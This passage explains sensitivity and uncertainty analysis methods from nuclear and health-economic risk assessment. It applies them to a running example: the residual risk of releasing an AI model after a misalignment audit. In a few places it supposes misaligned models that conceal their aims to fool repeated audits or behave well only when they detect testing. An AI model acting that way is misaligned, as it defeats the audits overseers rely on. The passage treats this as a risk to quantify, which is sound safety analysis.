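Other studies still use uniform percentages. *Cost-effectiveness analysis of adebrelimab in combination with chemotherapy for first-line treatment*, a lung cancer study, varied every input by 25% either way. The stated reasons were that 10% might understate the uncertainty, 50% might overstate it, and similar studies had used 20–25%. *A patient costing analysis of Lesotho’s cervical cancer screening program* used 20% because some of its cost inputs had no published confidence intervals.

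Varying every input by the same percentage would badly mislead a reader of the running example. If the developer varied each input by 25%, the bars for p, h and m would be almost the same width, with p's slightly wider, and none would go above 3×10⁻⁴. The diagram would reflect only the formula, not how much the developer knows about each input, and it would suggest that the model was safely within the line.

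Nuclear analysts commonly multiply or divide an input by 2, 5 or 10. Drouin and colleagues consider the results meaningful only if the analyst can justify the factor from an understanding of the issue, or sets up a monitoring programme to check it. Earlier PRAs that treated the same issue differently are one source of credible alternatives. The direction of the change should depend on the base case. Drouin and colleagues suggest trying a battery life 50% longer if the base case uses a deliberately short one, and 50% shorter if it assumes that operators successfully switch off non-essential equipment.

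For m, the range could come from the audit's test results. If the audit missed 40 of 200 misaligned models, the 95% interval gives a bar from 1.7×10⁻⁴ to 3.0×10⁻⁴. If it missed 1 of 5, the bar is wider, from below 1.2×10⁻⁵ to 7.8×10⁻⁴, because the audit was tested on fewer models.

Even justified ranges can be hard to compare. If the range for h covers everything an expert would consider possible, while the range for m is a 50% interval, the diagram will overstate the importance of h relative to m. Using the same level of confidence for every input avoids this. Taylor and Davis add that the ends of a 95% interval are unlikely values, and recommend also showing results at deciles or quartiles and at the point where the decision changes.

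Suppose the developer treats 0.001 to 0.1 as a 95% interval for h and assumes that the logarithm of h follows a normal distribution. Then h has a 50% chance of lying between 0.0045 and 0.022, which corresponds to an R between 1.0×10⁻⁴ and 5.0×10⁻⁴. The chance that h exceeds its switching value is about 10%. The plain bar would look the same if that chance were 0.1%, though a developer might reasonably respond differently.

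A more thorough version fixes one input at several points in its distribution in turn and samples the others at random. Gal and Benedict, in *A Computationally Efficient Alternative Method for Probabilistic One-Way Sensitivity Analysis*, point out that the number of model runs grows quickly. Four inputs at nine points each, with 10,000 samples at every point, would take 360,000 runs. That many runs is trivial for the formula in the example but can be a serious burden for a large simulation.

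### Non-linear models and linked inputs

The formula for R is nonlinear in f, so the effect of a given change in f depends on the starting value. Raising f from 0.05 to 0.2 adds 4×10⁻⁵ to R, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 2×10⁻³, about fifty times as much. In other models the result may peak in the middle of an input's range, and then a bar drawn between the results at the two ends does not show the worst case. Plotting the result at several points along the range reveals both problems.

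Sometimes the analyst should plot an output other than the ICER. A drug that costs £15,000 more and adds 0.05 QALYs has an ICER of £300,000. If it reduces QALYs by 0.05 instead, the ICER becomes −£300,000, which looks like a bargain even though the drug costs more and does harm. The prostate cancer study plotted net monetary benefit because its QALY gain fell below zero for some input values.

Varying one correlated input alone can produce an impossible case. *Cost-effectiveness of an integrated lifestyle intervention for obesity in southern Italy* needed one quality-of-life score for people with obesity and another for those who had kept weight off. Varying the scores separately would have produced cases in which keeping weight off made life worse. The analysts instead varied the difference between the scores while holding their general level constant, and then varied the level while holding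 the difference constant.

The audit's two error rates are similarly linked, because a stricter audit misses fewer misaligned models but fails more sound ones. The equivalent measures for a medical test are sensitivity, the share of true cases it detects (here 1 − m), and specificity, the share of healthy people it clears (here 1 − f). NICE treats these as a special case because they are usually correlated and can change with how people use or interpret the test. The developer could replace the two bars with one bar for strictness, running from 6.9×10⁻⁵ for a strict audit (m = 0.05, f = 0.2) to 6.3×10⁻⁴ for a lax one (m = 0.6, f = 0.01).

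In that case the link slightly shortens the bar. The link between m and h described earlier, through models that conceal their aims, would lengthen it. With m at 0.6 and h at 0.1, R is 6.6×10⁻³, more than six times the acceptance line. The developer should vary skill at concealment, which affects both inputs, and let m and h change together. NICE advises against threshold analysis for an input that is highly correlated with other influential ones, and that correlation would make the switching value for m unreliable here.

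### Errors in several inputs at once

Inputs can also combine to raise the risk even when they are uncorrelated. Doubling p raises R to 5.0×10⁻⁴ and doubling h raises it to 4.6×10⁻⁴, each about half the acceptance line. Doubling both puts R exactly on the line, which the tornado diagram does not show.

Risk achievement worth has the same weakness. The earlier two-pump system fails only when both pumps do, which has probability 10⁻⁴. That probability rises a hundredfold, to 0.01, if one pump is certain to fail, and ten-thousandfold, to 1, if both are. Adding the ratios for the individual pumps would give only 200. Drouin and colleagues therefore tell analysts not to add them. When one doubtful assumption affects several events, the analyst sets the probabilities of all those events to 1 together and reruns the whole model.

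In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (2019), Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and judged that 42% had failed to explore the combinations of inputs properly. They picture the possible values of three inputs as a cube. An analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All the points the analyst can reach lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, and that sphere fills about half the cube's volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25%. These volumes don't measure probability, and some corners may be very implausible, but it would be surprising if only one input were wrong in a model with many uncertain ones.

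For a model as small as the example, a table of combinations is an easy remedy. This table gives the highest miss rate m that keeps R within the acceptance line when f is 0.05.

| | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.01 | Any | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| h = 0.02 | Any | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| h = 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

A developer confident that m is about 0.2 can accept the risk wherever the table gives 0.20 or more. Someone who believes p is 0.5 would need an audit that misses no more than about one misaligned model in nine, even with h at its base value. Readers who disagree about p and h can each find the cell that matches their view and see the highest miss rate they could accept.

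Such tables become unwieldy with more than three or four inputs. Analysts sometimes instead set all the inputs to their best values together, then all to their worst, which in the example gives a range for R from 5×10⁻⁷ to 0.043. NICE warns that this becomes less helpful as the number of inputs grows. The upper figure is 43 times the acceptance line, but it requires all four inputs to be at their worst at once. The developer cannot say how likely that is without giving the inputs probability distributions and sampling them together.

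## Giving every input a distribution: probabilistic sensitivity analysis

In a probabilistic sensitivity analysis, a computer draws a value for each uncertain input from that input's probability distribution, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. The distribution of results gives the mean, the percentiles and the chance of exceeding the acceptance line.

### Choosing the distributions

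For the most important inputs, Drouin and colleagues accept distributions from two sources, Bayesian updating and expert judgement. In Bayesian updating, the analyst starts from general knowledge, such as failure records from similar plants, and revises it with the plant's own data. Analysts mostly use expert judgement for rare events. A classical confidence interval is not enough because it does not give probabilities for the possible values of a failure rate.

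For a new reactor design, analysts can borrow data from existing plants or from other industries and ask experts to adjust the data for differences such as higher temperatures. Drouin and colleagues expect parameter uncertainty to be greater for such designs. The developer of a new AI model would similarly have to borrow data from audits of earlier models.

NICE asks companies to justify each distribution with evidence for that input. If several distributions are plausible, the company should run a separate probabilistic analysis for each.

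The running example needs four distributions. A beta distribution suits m and f because it stays between 0 and 1, and its two parameters work roughly like counts. If the audit missed 40 of 200 misaligned models, the parameters for m are 40 and 160. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a normal curve, suits h because the developer's estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. To give p a distribution, the developer has to treat it as a frequency, the unknown share of models trained this way that turn out to be misaligned. In the table, the odds of misalignment follow a lognormal distribution.

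| Input | Distribution | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Lognormal odds, median 1:9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| m | Beta, from 40 misses in 200 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| f | Beta, from 5 false alarms in 100 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| h | Lognormal | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.027 |

The analyst must also decide which inputs are correlated. NICE asks companies to look for evidence of correlations, include them in the sampling and state what they assumed. If one input must always exceed another, the company should not enforce that order by artificially narrowing the inputs' distributions or by assuming without evidence that the two are perfectly correlated.

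Correlations between inputs can change the mean a good deal. Suppose the developer had little data on m and gave it a lognormal distribution with median 0.2 and 95th percentile 0.6. If the logarithms of m and h had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because models that hide well are also more dangerous, the mean of m × h would be about 60% higher than if m and h were independent. The results below assume independence.

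### Sampling and convergence

Monte Carlo sampling draws input values at random. Latin hypercube sampling spreads them more evenly. For 1,000 runs, it divides each input's distribution into 1,000 slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and matches the values of different inputs at random, so the runs cover every part of each distribution, including the tails. Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer runs than Monte Carlo sampling, so Drouin and colleagues recommend it, though they do not require it.

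The mean of a random sample has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the results and n is the number of runs. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many runs. Drouin and colleagues suggest repeating the calculation with more runs until the standard error stops changing much or falls below a limit chosen in advance.

In the example, σ is about 0.005 and the mean of R is about 1.2×10⁻³. (Values of h above 1, which the lognormal distribution produces about once in 2,000 draws, count as 1.) After 1,000 random runs the standard error is 1.6×10⁻⁴, too large for the developer to be confident that the mean is above the acceptance line of 10⁻³. After 100,000 runs it is 1.6×10⁻⁵, which is small enough. More runs estimate the mean more precisely but add no evidence about the inputs.

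### Why the mean is higher than the central guess

With all four inputs at their base values, R was 2.3×10⁻⁴, less than a quarter of the acceptance line. Sampling gives a similar median, 2.2×10⁻⁴, but the mean is above the line. The 5th and 95th percentiles are about 10⁻⁵ and 5×10⁻³. R has a 21% chance of exceeding the line.

Most of the difference comes from h. Its median is 0.01 and its 95th percentile is 0.1, so the logarithm of h has a standard deviation s of ln(10)/1.645, or 1.40. The mean of a lognormal distribution is its median multiplied by exp(s²/2), which gives 0.027. That is at about the 76th percentile, so h is more likely than not to be well below its mean. High values raise the mean more than low values lower it, because h can exceed its median by 0.09 or more but can fall below it by at most 0.01. The highest 5% of values contribute 40% of the mean.

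Nuclear results are skewed in a similar way. According to Drouin and colleagues, the mean in a typical PRA lies around the 70th to 80th percentile. The NRC generally compares the mean with its guidelines, so a licensee that submitted a median would understate the figure the NRC uses.

Simple sampling slightly overstates the mean in the example because the audit result is evidence about p. If most models trained this way were misaligned, this one would have been less likely to pass, so runs with a high p should count for less. Weighting each run by the probability of a pass lowers the mean of R to about 1.0×10⁻³. This leaves essentially no margin, compared with a factor of more than four for the developer's best guess.

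### Separating chance from ignorance

A single distribution of results can mix aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Nested sampling separates them with two loops. The outer loop draws a value for each quantity that is fixed but unknown, such as a failure rate. The inner loop holds those values constant and simulates the random events many times, which gives one curve showing the chance of each level of damage. Each new outer draw produces another curve. With 1,000 draws in each loop, the model runs a million times.

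The result is the family of curves that Kaplan and Garrick recommended. Helton, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Representation of Analysis Results Involving Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty*, generated 10,256 curves for the reliability of a coastal dike. They plotted only 50, because a chart of all the curves would be unreadable. They also showed how to summarise such a family with percentile curves, which mark, at each point, the level that a given share of the curves fall below.

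Suppose a developer releases 100 models that have passed the same audit, and the same unknown R applies to each. The table shows two points on each of three curves from the family.

| Value of R | Chance that at least one model causes serious harm | Chance that at least two do |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile, 10⁻⁵ | 0.1% | Below 0.0001% |
| Median, 2.2×10⁻⁴ | 2% | 0.02% |
| 95th percentile, 5×10⁻³ | 39% | 9% |

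The percentages within a row reflect chance alone, while the differences between rows reflect ignorance about R. If the developer merged the two loops and reported one averaged percentage, a reader could not tell how much that figure might change with further research.

### Inputs estimated from the same data

Nuclear plants contain many identical parts, and analysts usually estimate the failure rates of identical parts from the same data. If the estimate is too low for one valve, it is too low for every valve of that type. This link is called the state-of-knowledge correlation, and ignoring it can make a backup system look much safer than it is.

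Suppose a system has two identical valves and fails only if both fail to open. Let X be the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails. If X were known, and the valves failed independently, the system would fail with probability X². Because X is uncertain, the analyst needs the mean of X², written E(X²). The variance of X is defined as the mean of (X − E(X))². Expanding the square gives E(X²) − E(X)², and rearranging gives:

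E(X²) = E(X)² + variance of X

An analyst who draws a separate value for each valve gets only E(X)², without the variance term. The error grows with the uncertainty about X and with the number of identical parts that must fail together.

Drouin and colleagues illustrate this with figures from a 1981 paper by Apostolakis and Kaplan, in which E(X) = 1.5×10⁻³, E(X²) = 6.0×10⁻⁶ and E(X⁴) = 1.6×10⁻⁹.

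| System failure probability | With the correlation | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | E(X²) = 6.0×10⁻⁶ | E(X)² = 2.3×10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| Variance | E(X⁴) − E(X²)² = 1.6×10⁻⁹ | E(X²)² − E(X)⁴ = 3.1×10⁻¹¹ | 50.6 |

The mistake can also remove accidents from the model. PRA software commonly discards combinations of failures whose frequency is below a cutoff, for example 10⁻⁹ per year. It would drop a combination that includes both valves if the frequency appeared to be 5×10⁻¹⁰, even though the true mean is 1.3×10⁻⁹. Drouin and colleagues warn that this may matter more for future plants, whose estimated risks should be lower.

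To include the correlation, the analyst groups parts whose failure rates come from the same data. In each run, the software draws one value per group and uses it for every part in that group. Parts with separate data go in separate groups, so the correlation has less effect as plants collect more specific records.

#### Repeating the audit

A developer might hope to reduce the residual risk by auditing the model several times. If each audit misses 20% of misaligned models, and the misses are independent, five audits all miss with probability 0.2⁵, or 0.0003. But the developer does not know that the miss rate is 20%. Suppose it has tested the audit on very few models, and its beta distribution for the shared miss rate has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The parameters are then 0.6 and 2.4, and the chance that all five audits miss is:

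(0.6/3) × (1.6/4) × (2.6/5) × (3.6/6) × (4.6/7) = 0.016

Each factor is the chance that the next audit misses a misaligned model, given that all earlier ones did. The factors rise from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.52, 0.6 and 0.66 because each miss suggests that the audit is weak.

| Number of audits | Chance that all miss, if m is exactly 0.2 | Chance that all miss, if m is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
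| 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.042 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

Five passes would seem to reduce R from 2.3×10⁻⁴ to 4.6×10⁻⁷ if the other inputs stay at their base values and false alarms are independent. Once the developer allows for uncertainty about m, R is 2.3×10⁻⁵, 50 times higher. More test data would remove most of the difference. If the distribution for m came from 40 misses in 200 trials, the chance of five misses would be 0.0004, close to the value calculated without uncertainty about m.

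Test data would not solve another problem, which nuclear analysts call common-cause failure. An AI model that hides its aims well enough to fool one audit may fool all five for the same reason. In the extreme case, the audits always agree, so five passes provide no more evidence than one. Drouin and colleagues ask analysts to include both problems in the risk model, since allowing for one does not allow for the other.

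### Which inputs account for the spread

Variance-based indices, often called Sobol indices after Ilya Sobol, divide the variance of the result among the inputs. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is the variance of E(Y | X) divided by the variance of Y, where E(Y | X) is the average result for a given value of X. This is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the analyst learned the true value of X. The total-effect index is the share that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned every input except X. The difference between the two indices measures how much X affects the result through interactions with other inputs.

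In the example, h has a first-order index of 28% and a total-effect index of 87%, while p has indices of about 12% and 70%. The inputs m and f hardly matter because the developer has test data on them. About 60% of the variance comes from the interaction of p and h, since R is highest when both are high.

The indices depend on the scale used for R. For the logarithm of R, the first-order indices are 54% for h and 45% for p, and almost no interaction remains, because taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. The usual division of the variance also assumes that the inputs are independent. A high index shows where better evidence would narrow the estimate most, but not whether the evidence would change the decision or be worth its cost. Health economists calculate that separately, as the value of information.

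### Asking experts

There are no test data for h and p, the two inputs that account for most of the spread, so experts would have to supply their distributions. The NRC faced this problem in NUREG-1150, its study of severe-accident risk at five US plants. *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, one of the supporting reports, explains that the NRC used experts for important questions that data, simulation and the usual accident models could not settle. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150*, the experts' judgements made possible a full uncertainty analysis, which the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had lacked.

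*Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* reports that the first attempt relied mainly on in-house experts and project staff, and that peer reviewers strongly criticised it. For the second attempt, the project used about 40 experts from universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. It trained them in judging probabilities, helped them break questions into parts, interviewed them individually and documented the results. The experts provided about 1,000 probability distributions, and reviewers were much happier with the process.

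*Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Harper, Breeding and colleagues, 1990) reports the results from one of the panels, which considered six questions about what happens inside a reactor vessel during a severe accident, such as how much hydrogen would form and how the bottom of the vessel would fail. After their training, the experts heard a presentation of each question and had time to prepare and discuss their analyses before giving their judgements in interviews. Staff wrote up each interview soon afterwards and sent the write-up to the expert to check. The report includes each expert's distribution and reasoning and the combined distribution, so readers can see where the experts disagreed.

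The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, sets out ten steps, ending with documentation and peer review. The goal is to represent the "center, body, and range" of the technical community's views. The guidance leaves how to weight the experts largely to future work.

Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge. A reviewer of another NRC elicitation praised it for asking experts for ratios to a base case instead. An AI expert might find it easier to say that a model is three times as likely to cause serious harm as its predecessor than to choose between probabilities of 0.003 and 0.01. The reviewer also approved of training the experts on almanac questions, whose known answers can reveal overconfidence.

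### How good experts are at this

Analysts in many fields have used the Classical Model, a method for testing and weighting experts developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for several quantities whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. If the expert is well calibrated, about 10% of the true values will fall outside the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. On ten questions, a well-calibrated expert would have five or more true values fall outside that range only about once in 600 attempts. Experts get more weight if they are statistically accurate and their distributions are narrow, but accuracy counts for much more.

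Most experts do poorly. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 such questions from their own fields. A standard statistical test at the 5% level would reject about three-quarters of the experts as statistically inaccurate. Cooke wrote in *Resources* that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status.

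The experts' main fault is overconfidence. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) found that the true values in 6,761 forecasts from the same studies were concentrated at the extreme percentiles. They also printed the full results of a 2018 study in which 20 experts answered 16 test questions about ice sheets. About 40% of the true values fell outside the experts' 90% ranges.

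Averaging more experts' judgments may not fix this, because experts can share the same errors. Nane and Cooke attributed 55% of the variation in the ice-sheet results to the questions and less than 2% to the experts, using the ratio that defines a first-order index. On two of the questions, the true value fell on average at about the 94th percentile of the experts' distributions, so the panel as a whole guessed too low.

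The method of averaging also matters. Suppose one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as each expert's own range but very unlikely according to both. Cooke and colleagues call this a common and severe mistake. Averaging the probabilities instead gives a distribution that covers both experts' views.

Weighting experts by their test scores is more controversial. An early criticism, repeated in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), was that supporters had judged the weighted combinations by Cooke's own scoring formula, on the same questions used to set the weights. Cooke and colleagues addressed the reuse of questions by setting the weights on about 80% of them and testing on the rest. Weighting beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, though still by Cooke's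 formula. The weighted combinations were slightly less statistically accurate than the equally weighted ones but gave narrower distributions.

Luck does not seem to explain the differences between experts. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times to create imaginary experts with no consistent skill. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if skill made no difference. The accuracy score assumes that the test questions are independent, and *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for when they are not.

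A developer could test AI experts in this way on m by asking them to predict how many deliberately misaligned models an audit will miss, then running the audit. Good test questions for h are much harder to find, because serious harm from a misaligned model is rare and may have no close precedent. Experts who predict audit results well might not predict harm well.

Overconfidence about h would affect the mean of R as well as its spread. Suppose the experts' 90% range of 0.001 to 0.1 contains the true value only 60% of the time, as the ranges in the ice-sheet study did. A lognormal distribution widened to match still has a median of 0.01, but its mean is about 0.11, four times the original mean, even with h capped at 1. With the other inputs at their base values, the mean of R rises from 6×10⁻⁴ to 2.5×10⁻³ and crosses the acceptance line.

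## Bounding risk when no single distribution can be defended: probability boxes and cautious priors

In the running example, the mean of R depended heavily on a lognormal curve for h that no data supported, and widening that curve moved the mean across the acceptance line. An analyst who cannot defend any one curve can instead state only what is known about each input and calculate the highest and lowest risk consistent with that information.

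### Building a probability box

A cumulative curve gives, for each value x, the probability that a quantity is at most x. A probability box, or p-box, is a pair of such curves that bound the unknown true curve. If the two coincide, the p-box is an ordinary probability distribution. If the analyst knows only a range, the upper curve jumps from 0 to 1 at the bottom of the range and the lower curve jumps at the top.

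*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) describes several ways to build a probability box. An analyst who knows the type of distribution but only a range for each of its parameters can draw the box around every distribution that fits. Another method assumes no type of distribution and uses only facts such as the minimum, maximum and mean.

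Suppose that h must lie between 0 and 1 and has a mean of 0.01, and that nobody knows anything else about it. The chance that h is 0.1 or more is greatest if all of that probability sits exactly at 0.1 and the rest sits at 0, since any other arrangement uses up more of the mean. If the probability at 0.1 is q, the mean is 0.1q, so q can be at most 0.1. For a quantity with minimum a, maximum b and mean μ, the same reasoning gives:

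Lower curve, for x above μ: (x − μ) / (x − a)

Upper curve, for x below μ: (b − μ) / (b − x)

The lower curve is 0 below the mean, and the upper curve is 1 above it. For h, the box includes these values:

| x | Lowest possible chance that h is at most x | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 0.995 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1 |

The box is wide because very different beliefs about h have a mean of 0.01, such as certainty that h is 0.01, or a 99% chance that h is 0 and a 1% chance that it is 1. With the other inputs at their base values, R reaches the acceptance line when h is 0.044, so the chance that R is on or over the line is at most 0.01/0.044, or 23%. Because R is proportional to h, the mean of R is 2.3×10⁻⁴ for every distribution of h with a mean of 0.01.

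If 0.01 were the median of h rather than its mean, the mean could be anywhere from 0.005 to 0.505, with the upper end reached when half the probability lies at 0.01 and half at 1. The mean of R could then be as high as 1.2×10⁻², twelve times the acceptance line. A developer who asks an expert for a "best estimate" of h therefore needs to find out whether the expert is giving a mean or a median.

A p-box also discards information. Ferson and colleagues point out that some curves inside the box do not meet the conditions used to build it. The lower curve for h, for example, is a distribution with a mean of 0.056, which is not the mean used to build the box. An analyst who keeps the box but not the mean will therefore get wider bounds than necessary.

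The bounds are also only as reliable as the range. Ferson and colleagues warn that a range must cover every possible value, and some of these may lie well beyond anything yet observed. Overconfident experts would therefore set too narrow a range, which would make the bounds too narrow.

### Carrying bounds through a calculation

If the analyst knows only a range for each input, they look for the combinations that give the lowest and highest R. Because R rises with all four inputs, these are the all-best and all-worst combinations already calculated, which gave 5×10⁻⁷ and about 4×10⁻². If the input ranges are right, R lies between these limits, but the probability that it exceeds the acceptance line could be anything from 0 to 1.

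Software that works out each step of the formula separately can make this range too wide. In the formula for R, the product pm appears both above and below the division sign. Interval arithmetic treats the two as unrelated and may combine a high pm above the line with a low pm below it, which gives an upper limit of 0.075. Ferson and colleagues recommend rearranging the formula so that each input appears only once:

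R = h / (1 + (1/p − 1)(1 − f)/m)

This version gives the correct upper limit of 0.043.

When some inputs have p-boxes, the software cuts each box into, say, 100 horizontal slices, each covering a range of values and carrying a probability of 0.01. If two inputs are independent, the software combines every slice of one with every slice of the other, which gives 10,000 ranges with a probability of 0.0001 each, and assembles these into a p-box for the result.

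Analysts often don't know how the inputs are related. The Fréchet bounds limit the probability of a combination of events, whatever the relationship between them. If two events have probabilities a and b, the chance that both happen is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. The chance that at least one happens is at least the larger of a and b and at most a + b (or 1, if that is more than 1). Two audits that each miss 20% of misaligned models could therefore both miss anything from 0 to 20% of them, compared with 4% if their errors were independent.

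The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the European Union on food risks, gives a simple example in its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018). In the example, the concentration of a substance in a food has less than a 10% chance of exceeding 10 mg/kg, and daily consumption of the food has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 0.2 kg. Intake can exceed 2 mg a day only if concentration or consumption exceeds its limit, so the chance of that is below 15%, however the two are related.

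The same method works for R. With m and f at their base values, R equals 10⁻³ when h is 0.02 and p is 0.2, so it can exceed the line only if h is above 0.02 or p is above 0.2. Under the distributions used for sampling, the first has a 31% chance and the second a 27% chance, so the chance that R exceeds the line is at most 58%. Sampling the inputs independently had given 21%.

A probability near 58% would require an odd relationship between h and p, in which one is high only when the other is moderate, yet R still lands just above the threshold. If h and p were perfectly correlated, the probability would be 29%. Analysts who can rule out the odder relationships get narrower bounds.

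*Sensitivity in Risk Analyses with Uncertain Numbers* (Ferson and Tucker, 2006) uses a study of a sea dike to show how far bounds can differ from sampling. The dike fails if the stress from the waves exceeds the strength of its stone facing. Four inputs, including a factor for doubt about the model itself, had only ranges. Wave height and wave steepness had distributions of known type with uncertain parameters.

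| Method | Chance that the dike fails |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling, with a uniform distribution over each range | 0.000014 |
| Nested sampling, mean of 10,000 results | 0.00015 |
| Nested sampling, highest of 10,000 results | 0.008 |
| Probability bounds, inputs independent | 0 to 0.044 |
| Probability bounds, no assumption about dependence | 0 to about 0.24 |

The upper bound with independent inputs is about 3,000 times the result of ordinary sampling. It occurs when every uncertain value is at the unfavourable end of its range. Ordinary sampling almost never produces that combination, because it draws each input from a uniform distribution.

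### Pinching

Bounds that fall on either side of the acceptance limit can show what to study next, even though they leave the decision open. Ferson and Tucker "pinch" an input by replacing it with a single value or a precise distribution, as if research had settled it, and then measure how much the bounds on the result shrink.

In the running example, the analyst can pinch each input to its base value in turn. The last column gives the width of the range for R in orders of magnitude.

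| Input fixed | Lowest R | Highest R | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1×10⁻⁷ | 4.3×10⁻² | 4.9 |
| h | 5.1×10⁻⁶ | 4.3×10⁻³ | 2.9 |
| p | 5.6×10⁻⁶ | 7.7×10⁻³ | 3.1 |
| m | 2.0×10⁻⁶ | 2.0×10⁻² | 4.0 |
| f | 5.3×10⁻⁷ | 3.9×10⁻² | 4.9 |

Research on h or p would narrow the range most, and research on f would hardly help. But fixing any single input does not bring the highest R below 10⁻³. Fixing both h and p leaves R between 5.6×10⁻⁵ and 7.7×10⁻⁴, and no other pair brings the highest R below 10⁻³. A developer with these ranges would therefore need to learn about both h and p before the bounds could support a release.

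This conclusion assumes that research would confirm the base values. If research instead put h at 0.02 and p at 0.1, the range for R would again extend above the line. Ferson and Tucker recommend trying every value the input could take and reporting the range of reductions. For the dike, they measured uncertainty by the area between the two curves of the p-box. Pinching the model factor reduced the area by 41–60%, depending on the value chosen, and pinching wave height reduced it by 15–30%. Those two inputs always ranked first and second, but the ranges for the lowest three overlapped, so their order was unclear.

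The input with the strongest effect per unit may not be the most useful one to study. The dike's margin of safety was most sensitive to small changes in wave steepness, but pinching wave steepness removed only 2–5% of the uncertainty because its distribution was already fairly well known.

Analysts can also pinch a relationship between inputs. In a small example, Ferson and Tucker added two uncertain quantities without assuming anything about how they were related. Assuming independence reduced the area by 30%, about as much as learning the exact distribution of either quantity.

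These reductions can add up to more than 100%, unlike first-order indices for independent inputs. On an ordinary scale, pinching h removes 90% of the width of the range for R, p 82%, m 53% and f 10%, which add up to 235%. Each figure measures the effect of pinching one input alone, so the figures aren't shares of the total uncertainty.

### Bounds from tests without failures

Testing can bound a failure rate without a prior distribution. If a system fails with probability q on each use, it passes n independent tests without failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.001, this probability falls below 5% at 2,995 tests. After 2,995 tests with no failures, an assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.001. At this confidence level, the number of failure-free tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate being claimed.

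Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) note in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the number of tests rises to about 4,600 for 99% confidence. They add that the tests must represent real use and that the tester must recognise every failure. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would break the first condition.

To meet the acceptance line in the running example by this method alone, the developer would need 2,995 comparable models to complete their full period of use without causing serious harm. The method is more practical for the miss rate m. If an audit caught 59 out of 59 deliberately misaligned models, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that m was below 0.05 for models of that kind.

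A claim made with 95% confidence also does not limit how large the risk could be in the other 5% of cases. If we know only that R is below 10⁻³ with 95% probability, R could still be close to 1 in the remaining cases, and the expected risk could be as high as 0.051.

### The worst prior consistent with a stated belief

An imprecise prior is a set of starting probabilities, used when no single one can be justified. The range for p, from 0.01 to 0.5, can serve as such a set. Applying Bayes' theorem to each value, with m and f at their base values, gives a probability between 0.2% and 17% that a model that passed its audit is misaligned. Ferson and colleagues call a conclusion robust if it is about the same for every prior in the set, so this one is not robust.

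If the set of priors is too broad, evidence cannot narrow it. Suppose an assessor will not rule out any prior for a system's failure rate. One of those priors assigns probability 1 to a rate of 0.9, and no number of successful tests will change it, because Bayes' theorem cannot give weight to values that had none at the start. The assessor must therefore commit to some belief about the rate before testing can help.

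In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief, and the analyst finds the prior consistent with it that gives the worst result after the tests. Bishop and colleagues developed the method after an argument over the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software was originally required to have a probability of failure on demand (the chance that a protection system fails when called on) of at most 10⁻⁴. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review then found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler backup system could be trusted more, and the regulators accepted that figure.

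At one stage, people seemed to reason that they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, so claiming only 10⁻³ was cautious enough for that figure to be treated as true. Bishop and colleagues asked when such reasoning is valid. Suppose the assessor will say only that the failure probability is at most y, with confidence 1 − x. In the worst case, it is exactly y if the belief is right and 1 if it is wrong. The expected failure probability is then:

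y(1 − x) + x

To support a claim of 10⁻³ from a belief about 10⁻⁴, the assessor would have to be 99.91% confident in that belief. Even a 1% doubt can contribute up to 0.01 to the expected failure probability, which is ten times the claimed value.

Tests without failures improve matters quickly. A system that always failed would not have passed even one, so the worst case changes. Bishop and colleagues proved that the worst prior still has only two possible values, y with probability 1 − x and some higher value z with probability x. After n tests without a failure, the expected failure probability is:

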